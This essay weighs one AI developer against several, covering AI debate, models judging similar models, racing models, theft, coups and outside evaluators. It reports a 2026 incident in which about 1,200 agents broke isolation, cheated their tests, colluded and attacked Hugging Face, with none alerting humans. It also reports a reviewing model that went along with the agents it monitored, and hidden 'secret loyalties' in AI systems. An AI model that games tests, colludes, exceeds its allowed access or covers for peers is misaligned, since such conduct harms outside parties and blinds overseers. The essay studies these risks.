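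In a reply to the essay, a reader adds that people might be unable to defeat either of two superhuman AI systems on their own, yet still be able to decide which one wins. This would require the systems to be closely matched. If their strengths are 100 and 95 and people can add 10 to either side, people choose the winner, but if the strengths are 100 and 50, their help would not change the outcome. People would also have to know which system deserved their help, and a misaligned one would have a strong reason to pretend that it did.

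The reader also thinks unrelated systems could help people judge AI systems through debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and each points out the other's mistakes. Debate works only if the two AIs don't secretly cooperate to deceive the judge, which the reader thinks is less likely if their designs are unrelated.

### One model marking another's answers

To contain a dangerous system, a rival must first recognise that something is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how similarity between models affects one model's judgement of another. Each of 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro test twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in its own words. Nine models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral then judged whether the written answers were right, without seeing an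 answer key.

The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each judge was to each model it judged. On their scale, 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean they make more of the same mistakes.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because more accurate models tended to be more similar to good judges. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. The effect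 of similarity was larger for smaller judges.

The bias also extended to models outside the judge's own family. A company that uses a rival's model as a judge may therefore still get lenient scores if the two models make similar mistakes, as the most capable models tend to.

Their scale, like Kim and colleagues' random rate, doesn't account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. That matters less for judging than for counting shared errors, because a judge that finds the same wrong answer convincing will pass it whatever the reason. A bigger limitation is that the judges only marked exam answers. A model that can't tell a chemistry answer is wrong might still notice that another model is copying itself to a stranger's computer. The models are also from 2024 and much weaker than today's.

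In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models were less alike, probably because each had learned things the other hadn't.

### Twelve hundred agents and no alarm

In July 2026, many AI agents were in a position to raise the alarm about each other. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each working on its own task, and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

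These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

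The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another objected when an agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for data, and the proposal was dropped. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined it. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

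None of the 1,200 potential witnesses to the attack alerted a human, although a single warning might have been enough to stop it. METR found only three to six agents that even considered alerting people. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, 1,200 agents would have been an excellent safeguard, with only about a one in 170,000 chance that all of them stayed silent. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one.

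About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, so their decisions about whether to report one another were not independent. Copies have the same training and tendencies, and differ only in their tasks, what they have read so far and the random choices they make as they write. If a model's training makes it unlikely to report other agents, running 1,200 copies of it adds very little protection. Similarly, the backup computer on the Ariane rocket failed for the same reason as the original.

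Copies may also cooperate more easily. METR noticed that agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the same or similar models were working on similar tasks. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tests to get information for the others, and METR saw no sign of free-riding. These agents cooperated on a large scale with hardly any bargaining, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that rival systems would be too suspicious of each other to keep a bargain.

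The 90% figure covers only agents that had found the message board, many of which were already trying to cheat, so it doesn't show that nine in ten copies of the model would join any attack. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of their behaviour.

METR's methods give another example of a model judging related models. The agents' records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, analyse most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. METR found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Its summary of one plainly malicious act didn't make the malice clear, and a second AI agent assigned to review the case suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. METR found no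 evidence that Sol had lied, but couldn't rule it out. Without a comparison with another company's model, we can't tell whether Sol was lenient because it was related to the agents or because of a weakness that most models share.

### What a mixed group might do

Both models in the attack came from OpenAI, so we can't tell from the incident how Claude or Gemini would have behaved among those agents. They might have warned somebody, but other companies' models also misbehave. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents have set up similar message boards, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has recorded 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. A model that misbehaves by itself won't necessarily help a rival's model to do so, but these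 incidents are a reason not to assume that another company's agent would honestly report what it saw.

The agents at OpenAI also had a common interest, because a way to fool the scorer would have helped nearly all of them. A Claude agent with an equally impossible task might have joined for the same reason. An OpenAI agent assigned to protect Hugging Face's computers would have had a reason to resist the attack, even if it was the same model as the attackers.

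Researchers could separate these two explanations by varying both the developer and the task. They could give some agents a reason to cheat and others a reason to prevent it, using copies of one model in some trials and models from several companies in others. If agents reported cheating mainly when their tasks conflicted, a single developer could get much of the protection by giving copies of its model opposing tasks. If they reported mainly on other companies' models, merging the developers would remove the agents most likely to report cheating.

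## What fewer developers would do to racing, security and power

The break-even condition for replacing several developers with one leaves out how competition affects each developer's risk, which can change whether the replacement is safer. Four independent developers with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 3.9%, but if competition doubles each one's risk, the total rises to 7.8%. A single developer with a 5% risk, perhaps because no rival points out its mistakes, would be safer than the four if competition doubles their risk, but more dangerous if it has no effect.

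### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' AI systems don't affect the outcome.

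A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is the teams' enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anybody else is. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains about εse/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, but only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, at

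s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

More teams therefore mean less caution. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has little reason to worry about the safety of its own AI, yet skimping on safety improves its chance of winning just as much as it would with fewer rivals. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Since enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product, halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount.

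The result changes if teams know more. It also depends on μ, which measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the whole gap between the least and most capable teams. When μ is 5, it gains a fifth of that gap. The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
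|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Five teams are safer than two when each team knows only its own capability and ability matters a lot. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The result in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with weak teams taking the risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions when the runner-up is close behind, and the runner-up is usually closer when there are more teams. The table also shows that the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, which is a problem for anyone who wants developers to publish more about their progress.

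*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how fast companies develop AI rather than what precautions they take. It models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them own. Going slower usually reduces the risk because safety researchers learn more before each new capability arrives.

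With N companies, each will accept another month of delay only if a month reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain. In Gan's example with three companies, this comes to 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. A rule that slowed all three equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged, so as a group they would accept a delay that reduced the hazard by only 0.25% a month.

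| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from incentives, because Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given speed is the same however many companies there are. The figures therefore leave out the urn argument's extra draws. They are illustrations, and the row for three companies is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three companies would race at that speed.

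If N is 1, the formula leaves only r, so a single company would go as slowly as several companies under the common rule. In this model, a merger has no safety advantage over a rule that binds everyone. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because each company would gain by secretly speeding up.

### What rivals do for safety

Companies cannot expose each other's faults in either model. But Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought point out that competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

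*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions works faster and sells more, but it may be caught, in which case it earns nothing.

A simple extension to more companies shows that adding rivals can increase both the incentive to skip precautions and the chance of being caught. Suppose skipping precautions doubles a company's speed, and each careful rival has an independent 15% chance of exposing it. With two companies, cheating in this way raises a company's market share from a half to two-thirds, which is worthwhile unless the chance of exposure is above 25%. The only rival has just a 15% chance of exposing it. With four companies, cheating raises the share from a quarter to two-fifths, which is worthwhile unless the chance of exposure is above 37.5%. Three rivals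 together have a 38.6% chance of exposing it, just enough to deter cheating. If each rival had only a 5% chance, it would take 14 companies to deter cheating. Rivals' scrutiny therefore helps most when they can see a lot, but a company usually can't see inside another's training.

Companies also compete for staff, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this can encourage responsible practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and the story reflects well on his company. He also admits that this "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

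Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superhuman AI as well as to improve safety. The harm from racing outweighs the safety gains if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are. A sole developer would have no rivals to encourage, but it also couldn't lose recruits to a competitor.

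### The race that a merger would leave

A merger of American companies would still leave a race with China. Forethought reasons that a larger American lead would reduce the pressure to hurry, since a country a year ahead can pause for several months and stay in front. Combining the companies' computing power might lengthen the lead. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by trying to slow America down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause.

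In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, higher enmity could cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. If μ is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.3 have a 33% chance of disaster. If they merge into two national teams with an enmity of 0.9, the chance rises to 44%. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so this is only a rough picture of a race in which enmity varies between pairs. But it suggests that a merger could increase the danger by turning a commercial race into a military one.

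### Fewer targets and a richer prize

A single project would leave thieves fewer security systems to attack, and it would have more money and government help to protect its model weights. But those weights would also be worth more effort to steal. Suppose thieves attack each of three companies once, and each attack has a 10% chance of success. The chance that they steal at least one model is 27%. If merging the companies halves the chance that each attack succeeds, to 5%, but thieves attack six times, the chance is 26%.

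Forethought adds that a very large project might be easier to infiltrate, because every employee and building is a possible way in. A reader objected that, for the same total resources, one project should have less to defend, such as one set of software libraries instead of three. One of the writers replied with a case where total resources grow, because the government merges three companies of 100 people each and then expands the project to 1,000 to beat China. If each employee had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being a spy, the expansion would raise the chance of at least one spy from 26% to 63%. The number of people who can reach the weights probably matters more than the total staff, since with 50 such people the chance of a spy among them would be only 5%.

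They also disagreed about timing. The writer feared that a merger would prompt China to attack sooner, before the project had built strong defences. The reader thought that stealing an early model would do little harm, because the model could not cause a catastrophe or speed up the thief's research much. Early attacks matter mainly if spies who get in are still there when the models become dangerous, or if the models become dangerous sooner than the defenders expect.

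Another reader doubted that several companies could ever be as secure as one, since thieves can target the least protected. Forethought replies that the American government could provide strong security to every developer, or require it. On balance, Forethought expects that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but China would try harder to steal them. A merger is therefore more likely to keep a model away from terrorists than from the Chinese government.

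### What a sole developer could do with its power

A company with competitors loses customers if it keeps its best model to itself. A sole developer doesn't face that risk, and it might gain more from using the model than from selling it. Everyone else would then have only weaker AI, including the journalists, courts and opposition parties that might want to resist the developer or the government behind it.

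Forethought's greatest concern is a coup. Plotters today need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems did those jobs, the plotters would need far fewer people. They could give the systems a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group. The systems might work normally for years in the army and the civil service before helping the head of the AI company, or the president, to seize power.

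Rival developers have the expertise to find such a loyalty and a reason to announce it. If three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of detecting one, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them will. Government inspectors could also look for one in a single project, but they would be little help if the government was planning the coup. Because senior officials have limited time, governments would also work more closely with one project than with several, which would make it harder for either to check the other. A coup that led to a permanent dictatorship would be an existential failure even if nobody died.

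The law could limit a single project's right to make money, buy advertising or lobby politicians. Forethought hasn't seen a plan for such limits that looks strong enough, and asks what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. Competition is a harder constraint to remove than a legal limit, because a company that stops competing loses its business.

### A tentative verdict against one project

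Researchers at Forethought think a single Western AI project would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They also expect it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, since governments could regulate the race between Western companies without merging them, and China would probably speed up in response to a single project.

One reader of the note replied that who holds power matters only if people still control the AI. This is a reason for someone who is very pessimistic about alignment to reach the opposite verdict. Suppose a merger would reduce the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth, but would raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5% in cases where people keep control:

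| Chance of a takeover with several developers | Takeover or dictatorship, several developers | Takeover or dictatorship, one developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 51% | 43% |

The writers accept that a high enough chance of takeover could outweigh the danger of concentrated power, and say they haven't modelled the comparison. They list other ways they could be wrong:

- only a single project might be able to achieve good enough security;
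- regulation might fail to slow the Western companies down;
- China might lack the computing power to respond to a merger;
- someone might design a single project that really can't abuse its power.

The note dates from December 2024. The doubt about regulation has gained some support since then, because American restraint in 2026 has been mostly voluntary. The note's firmest conclusion is that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

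### Arrangements between one and many

Under Forethought's compromise, one project would pre-train and test models, and several companies would adapt and sell them. This would end the Western race to pre-train larger models and leave thieves with fewer pre-training systems to attack. Since the project couldn't sell products or lobby, it would also have less power than a complete monopoly. But every product would inherit the shared model's flaws, including any secret loyalty. Hidden traits can also pass between models with a common base, as the experiment with owls and number sequences showed. The companies could also still race in the later stages of training, which now add many of a model's abilities.

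A coalition could instead have each member train its own system at the same time, on its own computers. One reader of Forethought's note credits this idea to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Like Gan's common rule, it would remove much of the pressure to hurry, and no member would have the only powerful system. The members could also check each other's work. However, each system would add another chance for something to go wrong, and members that shared their methods might all make the same mistake. The coalition would also need to inspect its members' computers, because any member could win the race by cheating.

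An international AI project could follow the example of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members owned shares roughly in proportion to their use of the system, so the United States had the largest share but other countries also had a say. A similar AI project would reduce racing among its members and make it harder for one government to seize control. But it would still produce one main system, with one set of flaws, and decisions that need many governments' consent may come too slowly in an emergency. It also wouldn't end the race with countries outside it. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

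Developers already give most customers ordinary capabilities while restricting the dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. The Axios article *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes a similar limit on GPT-6 Astra. Restricting access lowers the risk of misuse and lets defenders repair their software before criminals get an equally good tool. It doesn't protect against a model that escapes its developer's control, since the full version still exists inside the company. It also lets the developer, or a government that influences it, decide which banks and countries can defend themselves best.

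Forethought suggests limiting that power by making the leading developer sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The developer might also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. These measures would keep rivals close but also spread dangerous capabilities, and they might intensify the race. A regulator could reduce this conflict by requiring wide access to general abilities while exempting help with weapons or hacking, although the same programming skill often serves both ordinary work and hacking.

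Complete openness between developers has similar drawbacks. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published every finding about capabilities would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Real companies would withhold some findings or publish late, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

Minimum standards would target careless developers without changing the number of developers. They suit dangers in which the worst developer determines the outcome, such as theft or misuse, and they don't give one company control. But Gan's figures suggest that they can't replace a limit on speed. With three companies, requiring each to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would lower the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the companies didn't respond by racing faster.

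A standard can fail if the tests behind it miss a flaw. Suppose four companies' models all have the same dangerous flaw, and each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of lacking a test that reveals it. If each company has its own evaluator, there is a 59% chance that at least one model passes. If one evaluator examines all four, the chance is 20%. If two evaluators examine all four and either can block a model, it falls to 4%. So when one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, several evaluators should each examine every company rather than divide the companies among themselves. According to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-wide body to test frontier models, and other AI leaders have endorsed the idea.

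### Outside evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) began a three-step plan: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

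Evaluators need to be inside a company because much of the danger comes before a model is on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

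Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six METR staff have company computers and office space, and can publish their findings without Anthropic's prior approval. Anthropic can remove some information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models work.

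A month later, OpenAI described a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains what each will do. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models while they are training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR now works inside both companies, which makes comparison easier but means its blind spots could affect both.

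The pilot is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise, though the pilot may lead to a fuller programme.

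An earlier review at Anthropic shows how much a company can still withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry in a race, and it fits the finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead and leaves outsiders unable to check METR's reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says this review was separate from the new evaluators' work.

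### Pauses and speed limits

Developers have paused some work, but so far each has decided for itself when to stop and start. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Siegler compared the mood that month to a motor race under a caution flag, except that no formal agreement stopped anyone from overtaking. In September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause at OpenAI after the company's agents probed American government websites. By early December, OpenAI had nevertheless released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz reviews in *AI #197*.

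The overall pace of AI development doesn't seem to have slowed. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). But METR was still doing its review when Amodei made his September appeal, so the finding can't show whether the appeal had any effect.

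On 30 November Amodei asked for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles:

- companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally;
- government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones;
- every frontier company would admit outside evaluators;
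- a much more capable model couldn't help to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work;
- an agency would stop models from passing certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match.

Amodei hasn't proposed values for those capability levels. He wants the rules to be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, as in a one-is-enough loss. The law would apply only to frontier companies, and the states could set stricter rules.

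Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he describes his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) points out that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

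By a rough estimate from Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72% if all three companies slowed their research enough to finish six weeks later, and to about 74% if only one did. A common rule that delayed everyone by a year would reduce it to 47%. These figures depend on a very high assumed risk, but the comparison supports Amodei's view that voluntary restraint by one company isn't enough.

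Some critics want much more than a slower race. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and that AI safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states would get ahead and that developers can build AI safely.

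A speed limit on AI development also needs a way to measure progress. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to pace frontier development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. A regulator could compare several companies' scores if they all used the same secret text. But base models have only been pre-trained, and later training can add dangerous skills without improving text prediction. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its finished models became more dangerous.
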